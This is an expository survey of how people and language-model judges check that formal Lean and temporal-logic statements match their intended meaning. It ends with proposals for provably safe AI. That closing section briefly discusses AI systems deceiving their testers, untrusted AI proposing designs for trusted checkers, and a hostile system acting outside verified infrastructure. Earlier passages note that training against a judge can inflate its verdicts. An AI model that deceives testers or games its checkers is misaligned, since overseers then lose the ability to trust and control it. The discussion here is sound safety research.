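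So more than four out of five accepted proofs did not pass as proofs of the right theorem. Without the Lean tools, the same agent had 20.2% of its outputs accepted, and 2.8% passed the strict test. The tools raised the acceptance rate by about 42 percentage points and the strict pass rate by about 8.

### Translating back into English

One automated method imitates a check that human translators use:

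1. One language model reads only the formal statement and puts it into English.
2. A second model compares this English text with the original problem.
3. The formal statement passes if the second model finds that the two texts mean the same.

The Herald system had a reported accuracy of 97% on miniF2F by this method. Ospanov and colleagues repeated the test and asked Lean experts to judge Herald's output. On one half of miniF2F, the automated judge passed 97.5% of Herald's output and the experts passed 62.7%. For another system, Kimina, the figures were 98.4% and 90.6%.

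Much of the gap probably comes from the number of attempts. Herald generated up to 128 translations of each problem, and the judge could pass any of them, whereas the experts looked only at the first one that compiled. Suppose a judge wrongly passes 5% of faulty translations. If its errors are independent, the chance that it passes at least one of 128 faulty translations is 1 − 0.95^128, or 99.9%. When each system had only one attempt, the automated judge was stricter than the experts, passing 49.6% of Herald's translations compared with their 55.3%.

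Back-translation can't reveal an error that disappears when someone reads the formula in the usual way. A model that translates `r ^ (1/3 : ℝ)` will most likely write "the cube root of r", which is what the original problem says. A second model that compares the translation with the original then finds the same wording in both, and can't tell from it that Mathlib's power differs from the real cube root when r is negative.

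### Asking a language model for a verdict

A simpler method is to show a model both texts and ask whether they match. Chen and colleagues tested this on 859 pairs that experts had labelled. Gemini 2.5 Pro agreed with the experts most often, in 85.8% of cases, and the other six models scored between 77% and 83%. The published scores of most models imply that about 62% of the pairs were faithful, so a judge that passed every pair would have been right about 62% of the time.

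Judges that do well on school and undergraduate problems can fail on advanced ones. Patel and colleagues built MA-Align from 200 graduate-level definitions and statements that an AI system had formalized. Every formalization compiled, and people labelled each one as aligned or misaligned. The team chose the items to balance the two labels better, which makes guessing less successful.

| Judge | Chen and colleagues' 859 pairs | MA-Align definitions | MA-Align statements |
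|---|---|---|---|
| CriticLean 14B | 81.7% | 68% | 56% |
| CriticLean 32B | 82.6% | 80% | 75% |
| GPT-5.2 | 82.1% | 86% | 80% |

CriticLean is a model trained to judge Lean statements. Its smaller version did little better than chance on the graduate statements, although it scored nearly as well as the others on the easier set. GPT-5.2 had an advantage because Patel and colleagues had tuned its prompt, with examples from their own collection. If definitions and statements each make up half of MA-Align, the margin of error on a score of 80% is about eight percentage points.

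Patel and colleagues used one of these judges, CriticLean 32B, to decide which statements in MathAtlas were faithful. The 9.8% figure therefore depends on a judge that is wrong on about a quarter of such statements.

The wording of the question affects which errors a judge makes. Ammanamanchi and colleagues tested models on 92 problems, most of them from public reports of faults and from corrections to the collections. Each prompt described one type of error, with examples, and asked whether it was present. GPT-5.2 found 91% of the errors, but only 24% of the errors it reported were real. It was much better at detecting missing conditions and wrong definitions than mistranslated goals or assumptions. Used this way, the model saves a human reader little time because it flags so many sound statements.

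Someone who asks only about the problem and its formal statement will also miss any error that depends on a third text. In the linear algebra example, the sentence that allows real numbers appears earlier in the book. A model might guess the convention from general knowledge, but it can't tell from the exercise whether the author follows it.

### Proving equivalence to a reference

If an expert has already written a trusted formal statement, Lean can help compare a new statement with it. The program tries to prove each statement from the other and passes the new one if both proofs succeed.

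Proving that two formal statements are equivalent doesn't by itself show that they mean the same thing. In ordinary logic any two theorems are equivalent, because each follows from any assumption. A prover with access to the whole Mathlib library could show that 2 + 2 = 4 is equivalent to any theorem in it. Poiroux and colleagues therefore designed BEq+, a test that allows only a few fixed kinds of proof step and restricts the step that searches the library, so that an unrelated theorem can't be used to settle the question. These restrictions make BEq+ miss many genuine matches. On 3,752 pairs labelled by hand, it recognized 48.3% of the correct formalizations.

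Han and colleagues tried to avoid both problems by breaking the reference into simpler consequences, which they call shadows. For the sorting specification, one shadow would be that the output is in ascending order, and another that it contains the same items as the input. A new specification has to imply each shadow, and the shadows together have to imply the new specification. A specification that required only ascending order would fail because it doesn't imply the second shadow. Language models draft the shadows, Lean checks that together they are equivalent to the reference, and experts step in when they aren't. This takes about ten minutes per problem.

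To test the methods, two mathematicians independently judged theorems that six AI agents had written and Lean had accepted, then settled their disagreements by discussion. The published rates imply that they judged 242 theorems and found 43 of them faithful. Han and colleagues also used a panel of three leading language models, each of which voted three times.

| Method | Theorems passed | Of these, faithful | Faithful theorems rejected |
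|---|---|---|---|
| Lean accepts the theorem and proof | 242 | 43 | 0 |
| Majority of the panel's nine votes | 17 | 4 | 39 |
| BEq+ | 20 | 8 | 35 |
| Shadow tests | 40 | 40 | 3 |

The panel agreed with the experts in 78.5% of cases and BEq+ did in 80.6%, but a judge that rejected all 242 theorems would have agreed in 82.2%. Most of the theorems the panel passed were wrong, even though passing one took at least five of nine votes, so the three models evidently made some of the same mistakes.

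BEq+ passed 12 unfaithful theorems after proving each equivalent to the reference. Han and colleagues explain that it checks only the final theorem, not the supporting definitions that a complete formalization needs. A theorem can therefore match the reference while those definitions are missing or wrong.

The shadow tests did far better, but they check only whether a new statement is equivalent to the reference, so they can't reveal an error in the reference. Han and colleagues had to withdraw one topology problem because its reference was wrong. If they had used the faulty cube-root theorem from miniF2F as a reference, the tests would have passed exact copies of it and rejected the repaired version. The tests also can't be used on a new problem until somebody has written a formal statement of it and judged that statement correct, which is often what the user wants help with.

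### Aligning phrase by phrase

A single verdict doesn't identify which part of a statement is wrong. Feng and colleagues therefore built FaithAlign, a set of 460 formalizations, 296 of them unfaithful. Experts linked each meaningful part of the English to the corresponding Lean code. A judge has to reproduce these links and label each as faithful or not. It can also mark a phrase that has no counterpart, such as a condition the formalizer forgot. The judge receives the English and Lean statements, the relevant passages from the source, the Lean definitions and any unstated assumptions.

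Of the 4,982 links, 750 are unfaithful. GPT-6 Astra was the best of eight models at finding them. Verdicts on whole statements, inferred from its judgments of their links, were right 93.1% of the time, averaged over faithful and unfaithful statements. But it found every error in only 34.3% of the unfaithful statements, and in only 4.5% of those with two or more errors.

The first figure may be enough for a user who only wants to reject bad statements, but not for one who wants to repair them, because a statement with one of its two errors corrected is still wrong. Astra tended to stop too early. When a statement had exactly two errors, it found exactly one of them 68% of the time, compared with the 48% expected if it had found each error independently. Repeating the test didn't help much, since on average the models missed nearly two thirds of the errors in all three attempts.

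Feng and colleagues then removed the source passages and the unstated assumptions. For 85 of the 146 formalizations in this second test, what remained had one reasonable reading that made the formalization faithful and another that made it unfaithful, so the correct answer was "undecidable". Astra gave that answer for 28.2% of these 85, the best result of any model. It called 46.3% unfaithful and 25.5% faithful.

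Astra could handle the mathematics. When given a passage that settled the reading one way or the other, it judged both versions correctly in 96.9% of cases. Without the passage, it usually added its own assumption and gave a definite answer. This is a serious weakness in a judge of formal statements, because people usually seek a second opinion to catch problems they haven't thought of.

Comparing a formal statement with the original phrase by phrase can also fail when every phrase looks right but the whole has an unexpected consequence. In an early version of a problem from CombiBench, a collection of combinatorics problems, the author had to express that N was the smallest period of a pattern. The author wrote that no number below N was a period, which is a natural translation. But Lean's natural numbers include 0, and 0 counts as a period of every pattern, because shifting a pattern by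 zero places leaves it unchanged. The assumptions therefore contradicted each other, which made the theorem trivially true. To find the fault, a judge has to work out what the condition implies.

All these methods assume that the source text or a reference is correct. One ProverBench problem contains the false claim that the whole-number solutions of x² + y² − 1 = 4xy satisfy x + u√3 = (2 + √3)ⁿ, where u = y − 2x. The source swaps x and u, so the left side should be u + x√3. For instance, x = 0 and y = 1 solve the equation and give u = 1. The correct left side is then 1, which equals (2 + √3)⁰, but the printed one is √3, which is not a power of 2 + √3. The Lean version copied this mistake and also omitted the condition u = y − 2x. Even a perfect judge of faithfulness would have objected only to the missing condition, because the swap matches the source.

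### How good are the human labels?

Each of these scores measures agreement with human labels, and the audits show how often experts get such labels wrong. For example, a check of ProofNet's own formalizations, which were supposed to be correct answers, found errors in them.

Few of the tests give a figure for agreement between annotators. Four experts spent about eight person-months annotating FaithAlign, and a second expert then reviewed each item. The final version kept 81.9% of the original links and labels, measured by overlap. This probably overstates how well two independent experts would agree, because the second expert started from the first one's work. But experts can also draw the boundaries of a phrase differently and still agree about whether a statement is faithful. ShadowBench had two mathematicians judge independently, but its scores compare each method with the verdicts the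 mathematicians reached after discussion.

Poiroux and colleagues found 118 errors in ProofNet's 371 statements, and the later audit's error rate of 38.5% corresponds to about 143. If both teams read the same versions, they disagreed on at least 25 statements, or 7%. They could have disagreed on many more, because each team may have flagged statements that the other accepted. The error counts from the miniF2F audits differ more, largely because one team counted simplifications as errors and the other apparently accepted them.

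Wrong labels can make a judge look worse than it is. If 7% of the labels are wrong, a judge that never errs will score 93%. *Pessimistic Verification for Open Ended Math Questions* (2025) reports that when GPT-5 mini and stronger models rejected ordinary-language proofs that annotators had accepted, most of the rejections pointed to real and serious errors that the annotators had missed. Smaller models, however, made many unjustified objections.

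Errors in the labels can also make a judge look better than it is. If the annotators and the model both overlook how Mathlib treats negative numbers, the test counts the model's mistake as a correct answer. Models learn from human-written text, so they may well overlook the same things people do. A score of 100% would show that the model agreed with the annotators on every item, including any they got wrong.

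### A verdict on a statement nobody has read

Suppose an AI system writes a formal statement, a model judges it faithful, and no person checks it. The chance that the statement is wrong depends on both the judge's accuracy and how often the system writes faulty statements.

Qwen3-235B's published scores on Chen and colleagues' pairs imply that it passes about 88% of faithful statements and 25% of unfaithful ones. Applied to 1,000 new statements, these rates give the following results:

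| Faithful statements among the 1,000 | Faithful and passed | Unfaithful and passed | Share of passed statements that are wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| 900 | 792 | 25 | 3% |
| 500 | 440 | 125 | 22% |
| 100 | 88 | 225 | 72% |

The same verdict from the same judge can therefore mean a 3% or a 72% risk of error. School problems formalized by a good system are near the first row. The ShadowBench theorems, of which 18% were faithful, are near the last, and 13 of the 17 that the panel passed were wrong. An automated judge is thus least informative for advanced mathematics, where people most want to avoid reading the statements themselves.

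The calculation assumes that the judge makes errors at the same rates on the new statements as on the old ones. MA-Align gives reason to doubt that. The rates also change if someone generates many candidates and keeps one that passes, as with Herald's 128 attempts, or trains a system to produce statements the judge accepts. ReForm used CriticLean 14B as a judge during training. CriticLean later judged 92.2% of the smaller ReForm model's miniF2F statements faithful, while human evaluators accepted 86.1%. On ProofNet, CriticLean and the human evaluators each accepted 69.4%, so training against a judge does not always inflate its verdicts.

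Anyone who plans to rely on a judge for thousands of statements can estimate how often the statements it passes are wrong by having people read a random sample of them. If the readers find no errors in 300 statements, one can be about 95% confident that fewer than 1% of all the passed statements are wrong. This assumes that the readers don't miss errors, and it applies only to statements produced and filtered in the same way.

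When a user is checking a single important statement, a model's objections are more useful than its approval, because a person can check an objection, and sometimes Lean can too. A model that doubted the cube-root theorem could propose r ≈ −143.55 and prove that the theorem fails there. The proof would show the user that something needed attention, though not whether the fault was in the Lean code or the original problem. A model that approves a statement can't supply such a proof, so the user has only its track record to go on.

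## Experiments with people who check formal specifications

Researchers have seldom measured how well people read formal statements. Siu, Leahy and Mann (2023), in *STL*, looked at papers from 2012 to 2022 on temporal logic, a family of formal languages for describing how things may change over time. They found 25 that claimed people can interpret such specifications. None had tested the claim on anyone but its authors, so Siu, Leahy and Mann ran their own test.

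### A robot and a flag

In the experiment, a robot on a grid had to reach a flag and carry it home without running into any opposing players, who never moved. Participants saw the starting positions and a specification that limited the robot's movements, and chose one of three answers: every route that obeys the specification wins, some route that obeys it loses, or no route can obey it. The specification was valid only in the first case.

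Suppose a specification requires the robot to stay clear of the opponents for the first 20 steps and to be home with the flag by step 30. Many of the routes that obey it win, but a route that crosses an opponent's square at step 25 also obeys it, so the specification is invalid.

Sixty-two adults took part. Most came from a pool of volunteers from the general public, but the researchers also emailed formal methods groups, and 13 participants counted as familiar with the subject. Everyone received an explanation of the notation, answered practice questions with feedback, and then judged 30 cases. They earned $5 for taking part and 67 cents for each correct answer, with a $25 bonus for the best score.

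Participants got 13.6 cases right on average, or 45%, with a standard deviation of 20 percentage points. Guessing among three answers would give 33%. But half of the specifications were valid, so a person who answered "valid" every time would have scored about 50%, more than the average participant.

Participants erred mostly by accepting faulty specifications. They were right more often than not when a specification was valid, but less than half the time when it allowed the robot to lose. Siu and colleagues suspect that many participants looked for one winning route and stopped when they found it. One winning route is weak evidence that a specification is valid, since most faulty specifications also allow plenty of good behaviour. This bias is especially harmful in someone whose job is to catch bad specifications.

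### Format, expertise and confidence

Each participant saw specifications as formulas, as English text with one condition per line, and as decision trees. The form made no significant difference to accuracy, though participants tended to prefer the English, so unfamiliar symbols can't have been the main difficulty. But the English translated the formula literally, and explaining what the formula implied might have helped more. If an AI system merely puts a specification into English, its user may feel more comfortable without judging the specification any more accurately.

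People who knew formal methods scored higher, but the relation was weak (a rank correlation of 0.28), and scores within the group varied a good deal. Siu and colleagues point out that experts in formal methods often build specifications, or write programs that build them, and don't necessarily practise looking for ways to satisfy a rule while defeating its purpose.

Participants' confidence was almost useless as a guide to their accuracy. Across all participants, confidence was slightly higher for correct answers, but the difference was too small to matter in practice. The 13 who knew formal methods were very confident, and the researchers detected no difference between their confidence in right and wrong answers. Thirteen people are too few to establish much about experts in general, but the finding is a reason not to accept an expert's confidence in place of evidence about how often that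 expert is right.

### Making people show their work

Siu and four other researchers then worked on ways to improve people's judgment. *STL* (Hurley, Paleja and colleagues, 2024) used a simplified version of the game, in which the robot had to reach a goal within 30 steps and stay at least two squares away from its opponents. Participants only had to decide whether the specification guaranteed a win. Fifty-five people each judged ten cases.

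A control group judged whether a specification was valid without having to draw routes. The other participants had to draw three routes that obeyed the specification and won before they could call it valid, or one that obeyed it and lost before they could call it invalid. About half of these participants also had software that rejected any route that broke the specification.

| Group | Correct answers | Average time |
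|---|---|---|
| Answered without drawing routes | 62% | 20 minutes |
| Drew routes, no feedback | 66% | 36 minutes |
| Drew routes, with feedback | 67% | 40 minutes |

These figures leave out eight people who had evidently given up. With two possible answers, guessing would score 50%, so the overall figure of 65% isn't comparable with the 45% from the earlier experiment. All three groups did better than chance, and the differences between them were not significant. But the groups were small, and from the published averages and spreads, the effect of drawing with feedback could plausibly be anything from a loss of about 6 points to a gain of about 16. One session of this exercise may therefore produce a useful improvement, but not a dramatic one.

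Without feedback, 34% of the routes participants drew broke the specification, sometimes because the participant had miscounted by one step or ignored part of the specification. When a specification was invalid, people who wrongly approved it were more likely to have drawn routes that obeyed it than people who rightly rejected it. So some people understood the rules well enough to follow them but still approved an invalid specification, and some of those who rejected one had drawn a route that it forbade.

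Three winning routes show only that the robot can win. Someone approving a specification has to be satisfied that no losing route exists, and drawing winning routes may even distract from looking for a losing one. One participant described a better approach: "I imagined my robot was 'suicidal' and was trying to get tagged." Hurley and colleagues suggest testing whether lawyers, compliance officers and forensic accountants, who look for such cases professionally, do better than experts in formal methods.

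### No cookie until the homework is done

In the robot experiments, people could fail by misreading the specification or by not foreseeing its consequences. Another group of researchers studied misreading on its own. Two of them had attended a talk in which a roboticist made a mistake while introducing linear temporal logic, and neither the speaker nor the audience noticed.

Linear temporal logic, or LTL, describes a sequence of states, in each of which certain simple statements are true or false. It adds the operators "always", "eventually", "in the next state" and "until" to ordinary logic. Prasad, Greenman and colleagues (2026), in *Eventually, Understanding*, give this example:

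`not(cookie) until homework-done`

A parent would probably read "no cookies until the homework is done" only as a ban on cookies before then. In LTL, "until" also requires that the homework get done at some point. Some people miss this requirement. Others wrongly think that a cookie must be eaten at the moment the homework is finished.

| What the child does | LTL | If one forgets that the homework must get done | If one thinks the ban must end with a cookie |
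|---|---|---|---|
| Finishes the homework and takes a cookie at that moment | allowed | allowed | allowed |
| Finishes the homework and never takes a cookie | allowed | allowed | forbidden |
| Never finishes the homework and never takes a cookie | forbidden | allowed | forbidden |
| Takes a cookie before finishing the homework | forbidden | forbidden | forbidden |

The third row applies to the turnstile at the zoo. When the seemingly correct rule "The barrier is locked until somebody pays" is written with LTL's "until", it also requires that somebody pay. No turnstile can guarantee that, so the specification is false on a day without visitors.

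Greenman, Saarinen and colleagues (2022) collected such misreadings in four rounds for *Little Tricky Logic*. They used the first round, with 90 students, to find promising questions, and then tested three other groups. The students had all taken a course in applied logic, and the researchers who took part worked mainly in formal methods or AI.

| Group | Wrong when putting a formula into English | Wrong when putting English into a formula |
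|---|---|---|
| 57 students, 2021 | 23% | 47% |
| 29 researchers, 2021 | 15% | 28% |
| 11 students, 2022 | 24% | 47% |

About half of the 57 students forgot at least once that "until" requires the second event to happen, and so did two of the researchers. Four researchers misread a formula that roughly means "if the red light is on, it is on three states later". LTL applies this rule only to the first state unless the formula begins with "always". People tend to read it as a permanent rule, and so believe that the system has a lasting guarantee that it lacks.

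Writing was harder than reading, even for researchers. One task was to express that a red light is on in exactly one state, which need not be the first. A common kind of answer was

`eventually(Red and after(always(not Red)))`

where `after` means "in the next state". This looks right, but suppose the light is on, then off, then on, then off forever. In the third state the light is on and never comes on again, so the formula is true, although the light was on twice. The writers had assumed that "eventually" picks out the first time the light is on. Greenman and colleagues found the same assumption in a published robotics paper.

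The lower error rate for reading is encouraging for people who review formulas written by an AI system, but these were single short formulas. If a reader misreads 15% of such formulas and the errors are independent, the chance of misreading at least one in a specification with ten such clauses is 1 − 0.85^10, or about 80%. Not every misreading would hide a fault. *Misconceptions in Finite-Trace and Infinite-Trace Linear Temporal Logic*, a later study by Greenman, Prasad and colleagues, covered a variant of the logic for finite sequences and again found mistakes among experts.

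### Old errors in a new notation

Psychologists knew before these experiments that people make predictable mistakes with words like "if" and "not". In the 1990s some supporters of formal methods hoped that an exact notation would help. Loomes and Vinter (1996), in *Formal methods*, reported early experiments in which people reading formal specifications often relied on rules of thumb and judged by what seemed likely, which suggested that the notation did not help.

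*Applying Software Metrics to Formal Specifications*, by Vinter, Loomes and Kornbrot, gives the fullest account of this work. Across four experiments, they gave reasoning tasks to 120 people who had some training in logic and knew Z, a notation for specifying software. In one task, the specification of a nuclear reactor stated that if the cooler's temperature is above the maximum, the reported status is not "OK". Participants had to say what they could conclude about the temperature, given that the status was not "OK".

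The answer is nothing, because the specification doesn't exclude other reasons for a bad status. In ordinary conversation, though, most of us would assume the reactor was too hot, and some trained users of Z drew that kind of conclusion too.

In the experiment on "if", participants were right 98% of the time when they could reason forwards, from "if p then q" and p to q, but only 83% when they had to reason backwards, from "if p then q" and not-q to not-p. Those who saw specifications about realistic systems averaged 90%, and those who saw abstract ones about colours and shapes averaged 79%. On many tasks in the other three experiments, however, the abstract group did better. More experienced users of Z made fewer mistakes.

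Vinter and colleagues used the results to build a formula that predicts how likely a given person is to draw a given inference correctly. Suppose a missile system has the rule "if the missile's position differs from the target's, report a miss", and it reports a hit. The reader should infer that the two positions are the same. The formula gives an expert a 96% chance of doing so, and the published coefficients give a novice about 79%. If the rule is instead written as "if the report is a hit, the positions are the same", the predicted chances rise to 99.5% and 97%, even though the two rules are logically equivalent because every report is either a hit or a miss. These predictions come from a model fitted to one experiment, and nobody tested them on missile engineers. But they suggest that an author can help readers more by choosing among equivalent statements than by changing the notation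 of a single statement.

In a pilot study, every participant made the same error when translating one simple piece of Z into English. If reviewers tend to make the same errors, a second reviewer adds much less protection than if their errors were independent. The same is true of a second formalizer. Vinter and colleagues warn that peer review may therefore miss such errors.

### Judging cases instead of formulas

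If people have trouble foreseeing what a formula allows, one remedy is to show them. Some evidence suggests that people express what they want better through examples than through rules. In *Inference of Human-derived Specifications of Object Placement via Demonstration* (2025), participants demonstrated how they wanted objects arranged and also specified the arrangement themselves. An algorithm inferred a specification from the demonstrations. Participants tended to agree that the inferred specification captured what they had meant, and tended to disagree that their own did. However, many rules can fit a few demonstrations, and an algorithm has to choose among them. It may choose well for object placement and badly for something less familiar.

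*LLM-Based Test-Driven Interactive Code Generation* (2024) applies a similar idea to AI-written code. Its system, TiCoder, uses tests to work out with a developer what the code should do. The accompanying user study measures whether Python developers judge the code correctly, how long they take and how much mental effort they need. A study of people who review Lean statements ought to measure all three, because busy reviewers may stop using a method that improves accuracy but doubles the effort.

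Who chooses the examples also matters. The participants who drew routes had to find the case that exposed the error themselves, and many didn't. If a program had shown them a route that obeyed the specification but ran into an opponent, they would probably have rejected the specification at once. Hurley and colleagues propose generating such borderline cases automatically. This is easy in the game, because the program can check whether a route wins. When only the user can judge success, the program can offer varied cases, one of which may look wrong to the user.

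Siu and colleagues suggest another way to avoid the bias towards approval, by showing people several specifications and asking which one is right. The differences between the specifications would also draw attention to questions that would not come up from reading any one of them alone, such as how the clinic wants to order patients with the same date.

There is less evidence about people who review AI-written mathematics. In *FormalTCS* (2026), a benchmark of research-level problems in theoretical computer science, experts revised 31% of the formal theorem statements but only 15% of the formal proofs. This doesn't show how many faulty statements the experts left unchanged. Measuring that would require giving them statements with known faults.

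### A famous definition and a long queue

All of these experiments were small, and most participants were students or members of the public. Most sessions were short. The longest of the LTL surveys took a median of 93 minutes, and the later robot experiment took 20 to 40 minutes. Greenman and colleagues' participants worked without the software that would normally help them test a formula. The main results concern temporal logic, which has its own pitfalls, such as having to imagine every route across a grid, that a mathematician reading a Lean theorem about primes doesn't face.

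The robot experiments also tested something narrower than the correspondence judgment, because participants only had to predict the consequences of a formula. The researchers could grade the answers because they had fixed an exact goal in advance. But once the goal is exact, software can check whether a specification guarantees it, without a human judge. Hurley and colleagues argue that if people can't validate such a simple intention, they will probably do worse with harder ones. One could object that people know their own work better than a made-up game, and that a nurse would notice a strange appointment list faster than a volunteer notices a strange route. The argument and the objection may both be right, since a nurse may recognise a bad list without foreseeing that the specification allows it.

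The results are probably too pessimistic for a famous definition in a shared library. In the experiments, each person read a specification once and judged it alone. Mathlib's statement of the Riemann hypothesis had many readers with different habits, who could take as long as they liked and prove consequences to test their understanding. The first announced version had a flaw that its author missed, but two other mathematicians soon noticed it. A community can catch a flaw that most of its members would miss, because only one of them has to find it and the others only have to recognise it once they hear of it, which is much easier.

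An engineer who approves dozens of AI-written specifications a day works in conditions much closer to those of the experiments. She reads each specification alone and may not learn for months whether she was right. Suppose that 20 of 200 specifications are wrong and that she judges both correct and wrong ones with the 65% accuracy of Hurley and colleagues' participants. She approves 7 wrong specifications and 117 correct ones, so 5.6% of what she approves is wrong, compared with 10% before her review. She also sends back 63 correct specifications. Her employer is unlikely to tolerate that for long, and she will feel pressure to approve more. If she comes to approve 80% of the correct specifications and catches only 40% of the wrong ones, she approves 12 wrong specifications, and their share of what she approves rises to 7.7%.

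Unlike the participants, she may be tempted to read less carefully over time. Half of the specifications in the first robot experiment were bad, but if the AI system is usually right, she may go a whole morning without finding a fault. Nobody seems to know how strong this effect is for formal specifications. Her company could measure it by slipping specifications with known faults into her queue and counting how many she catches.

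## Proposals to prove AI systems safe

Some researchers hope to prove that a powerful AI system will not cause harm, a much larger claim than one about a robot reaching its flag. Nobody has built a system with such a proof, so the evidence is mostly arguments about designs. The fullest design comes from a position paper with 17 authors.

### A model, a specification and a verifier

Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI*, call an AI system "guaranteed safe" if it comes with a quantitative guarantee that rests on three components:

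- a *world model*, which describes mathematically how the system's actions affect its surroundings;
- a *safety specification*, which describes mathematically which effects are acceptable;
- a *verifier*, which provides a certificate that the system meets the specification in the world model.

They include a world model because a rule about a program's outputs captures little about harm. An instruction to open a valve may be harmless or deadly, depending on the pipes and who is standing next to them. In Zave and Jackson's terms, the safety specification corresponds to the requirement R and the world model to the domain knowledge W.

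The formal definition represents the AI system as a policy π, which chooses each action based on what the system has observed and done so far. The world model m takes a state of the world and an action and returns what may happen next. If the odds are unknown, it can return a set of probability distributions. The specification assigns a number ψ(π, m) between 0 and 1, which the verifier computes or estimates. The system qualifies if the result falls within a permitted range. For example, if ψ is the probability that nobody gets hurt, the range might start at 0.999999.

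The formula refers to m, a model of the world, rather than to the world itself. Dalrymple and colleagues show in a footnote how an imperfect model weakens the guarantee. If the model is wrong with probability at most ε at each step, a policy that provably meets the specification for n steps in the model will meet it in reality with probability at least (1 − ε)ⁿ. Over 1,000 steps, this lower bound is 99.9% if ε is one in a million, but only 37% if ε is one in a thousand. The verifier can't supply ε, so somebody has to estimate it from experience of the world.

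The designers can also make the model more cautious by allowing a range of human behaviours instead of predicting what a person will do. The proof then has to cover them all. A model in which pedestrians may do anything physically possible is easy to believe, but nobody could use it to prove that a car will never hit anyone, unless perhaps the car moved at walking pace.

The verifier also requires a correspondence judgment. Its proof concerns π, a mathematical function, so somebody has to judge whether the machine in use computes that function. Dickson (2024), in *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety*, asks how the owner of a DNA synthesis machine could know that its circuits match those in the proof and contain no back door. This is even harder for a chatbot user to check, since the company could send a valid proof about one system and run another.

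### Screening DNA orders

One of the examples in Dalrymple and colleagues is an AI system that screens requests to synthesize DNA and similar molecules. Its specification is to reject sequences that could help someone produce pathogens, toxic chemicals or other substances that damage human health, and to accept those that could benefit people. The world model describes how molecular structure relates to disease. For each sequence, the system has to verify that the risk of harmful use stays below a conservative bound. Even if every proof is valid, people still have to make at least six judgments:

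| Component | Judgment | How it could go wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Specification | Which effects count as harm? | The rule mentions human health, so a virus that kills wheat might pass |
| Specification | Which sequences must the system accept? | A system that refuses every order meets the half of the rule about rejection |
| Specification | How much risk is acceptable? | A bound of one in a million per sequence allows an expected 50 harmful uses in 50 million sequences |
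| World model | Does it relate structure to disease correctly? | A molecule causes illness in a way that nobody has discovered |
| World model | Does it describe the people at risk? | Data from healthy adults give the wrong answer for infants |
| Verifier | Does the machine make the sequence that the system approved? | A fault in the machine changes the product |

The wheat virus shows how easily a specification can omit a harm. Dalrymple and colleagues introduce the problem as one of harm to individuals or to civilisation at large, which would certainly include a famine. Their specification, in the next sentence, mentions only human health. They offer it as a sketch, and one could argue that famine damages health, but a formal version would have to specify whether famine counts.

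No single expert could make all six judgments. Biologists can assess the model and engineers can assess the machine, but neither group has special authority to decide how much risk the public should bear. Dalrymple and colleagues want the specification to express society's criteria for risk, ideally after collective deliberation.

Another example from Dalrymple and colleagues is replacing old, insecure software with verified versions. An AI system would read the old code and infer its "intended function". But code records what a program does, including its mistakes. A system that had only the code of Java's faulty binary search might take the overflow for part of the design. Dalrymple and colleagues also want the AI system to work out the specification with the people who depend on the software, who are a better source than the code for what it was meant to do.

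### Tegmark and Omohundro's case for proof

*Provably safe systems* (Tegmark and Omohundro, 2023), an earlier and bolder paper by two of the 17 authors, argues that proof is the only path to guaranteed control of AI systems more capable than people. A clever system can deceive its testers, but it can't prove a falsehood or do what is provably impossible. People also don't need to match its intelligence to check its proofs, since one proof checker takes only 300 lines of Python. Tegmark and Omohundro imagine chips that run a program only if it carries a proof that it obeys agreed rules, and drones and DNA synthesizers that reject commands without such a proof.

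They also argue that anything weaker than proof will eventually fail. By Gödel's completeness theorem, a statement that is true in every model of a theory has a proof. Computers have only finitely many states. If a safety property of a computer has no proof, they conclude, there must be some way to violate it, which a capable adversary may find.

This is a good argument for an exact property of an exactly described machine, although the proof may be too long for anyone to find. It doesn't help if the property leaves out something people care about, because the adversary can then do damage without violating the property. It also doesn't help if the real machine differs from its description. Dalrymple and colleagues mention that attackers have already broken into some formally verified systems through physical properties of the hardware. Tegmark and Omohundro propose extending proof to the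 hardware, including sensors that detect tampering and erase secret keys. That would close many such gaps, but each new proof would depend on a physical model that somebody has to check against real chips.

Tegmark and Omohundro divide the work into four steps: discovering the algorithms, writing the specification, writing the program, and proving that it complies. In 2023 they thought the last two were the hard ones. They wanted to leave the specification to people, with AI helping to make sure it included everything desirable. AI systems have since become far better at proofs, as Alpöge's 17 million lines of Lean show, so writing the specification is now a larger share of the difficulty.

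The later paper is more cautious than *Provably safe systems*. Dalrymple and colleagues still think that testing alone can't provide strong enough guarantees, but they recommend their approach as part of a portfolio and accept that other routes to a guarantee may exist.

### Can anyone model the world well enough?

Dickson thinks that these proposals rely on formal verification to do something it has never done. To show what it can do, he cites the software that helped land the Perseverance rover on Mars in 2021. A tool called PropCheck verified that the program would not fail because of flaws in its design. The guarantee did not cover a defective transistor in the computer, let alone the success of the landing. By the figures he cites, about half of all Mars missions have failed, and software accounts for about 20% of the risk. If verification removed all of the software risk, the failure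 rate would fall from about 50% to about 40%.

His main example of what verification can't do is DNA screening. He believes the only precise way to predict a new virus's effects is to simulate the virus and a human body over several years. In 2022, one of the most advanced cell simulations covered 20 minutes in the life of an unusually simple cell, while a human body has an estimated 36 trillion cells. The data for such a simulation are missing too. A map of about a millionth of a human brain filled 1.4 petabytes. The talk *Formal Verification is Overrated* makes the same objection more colourfully, saying that such a model would take something like a thousand years of progress in microbiology.

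A reader's comment on Dickson's article calls this a straw man because the proposals include much narrower checks, such as proving that a synthesizer can't make certain known pathogens. This is only partly fair. Dalrymple and colleagues do list that check, but their worked example covers any sequence that could help produce a harmful substance, and Dickson's objection fully applies to that example.

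Dickson probably overstates the need for simulation, however. Omohundro replied to him online that one can often prove something about a system without working out its whole future, and gave the example of a weight on a spring. If the weight has mass m and the spring has stiffness k, its distance x from the resting position obeys

m · d²x/dt² = −kx.

So the energy E = ½mv² + ½kx², where v is the speed, never changes. Since ½mv² can't be negative, x can never exceed √(2E/k). This short proof covers all future time. It would fail if someone pushed the weight, because the equation doesn't account for a push.

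Nobody knows a comparably simple law for how a virus affects the human body. But a screening system would not have to predict the effects of new viruses if it accepted only sequences that biologists already know to be harmless. Dalrymple and colleagues call such a rule conservative, meaning it is sufficient for safety but not necessary. The system would also refuse new sequences that might have become medicines, which the other half of the specification requires it to accept.

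Omohundro agreed with most of Dickson's specific points but drew different conclusions. He wrote that engineers can design new systems to be verifiable rather than having to verify existing ones. He aims to protect infrastructure against AI attacks. An untrusted AI system could propose a design and a proof, and a trusted checker would accept the design only if the proof was valid. This approach is easier to defend than trying to prove how the AI system itself will behave. But another participant pointed out that a hostile system could still act outside the protected infrastructure.

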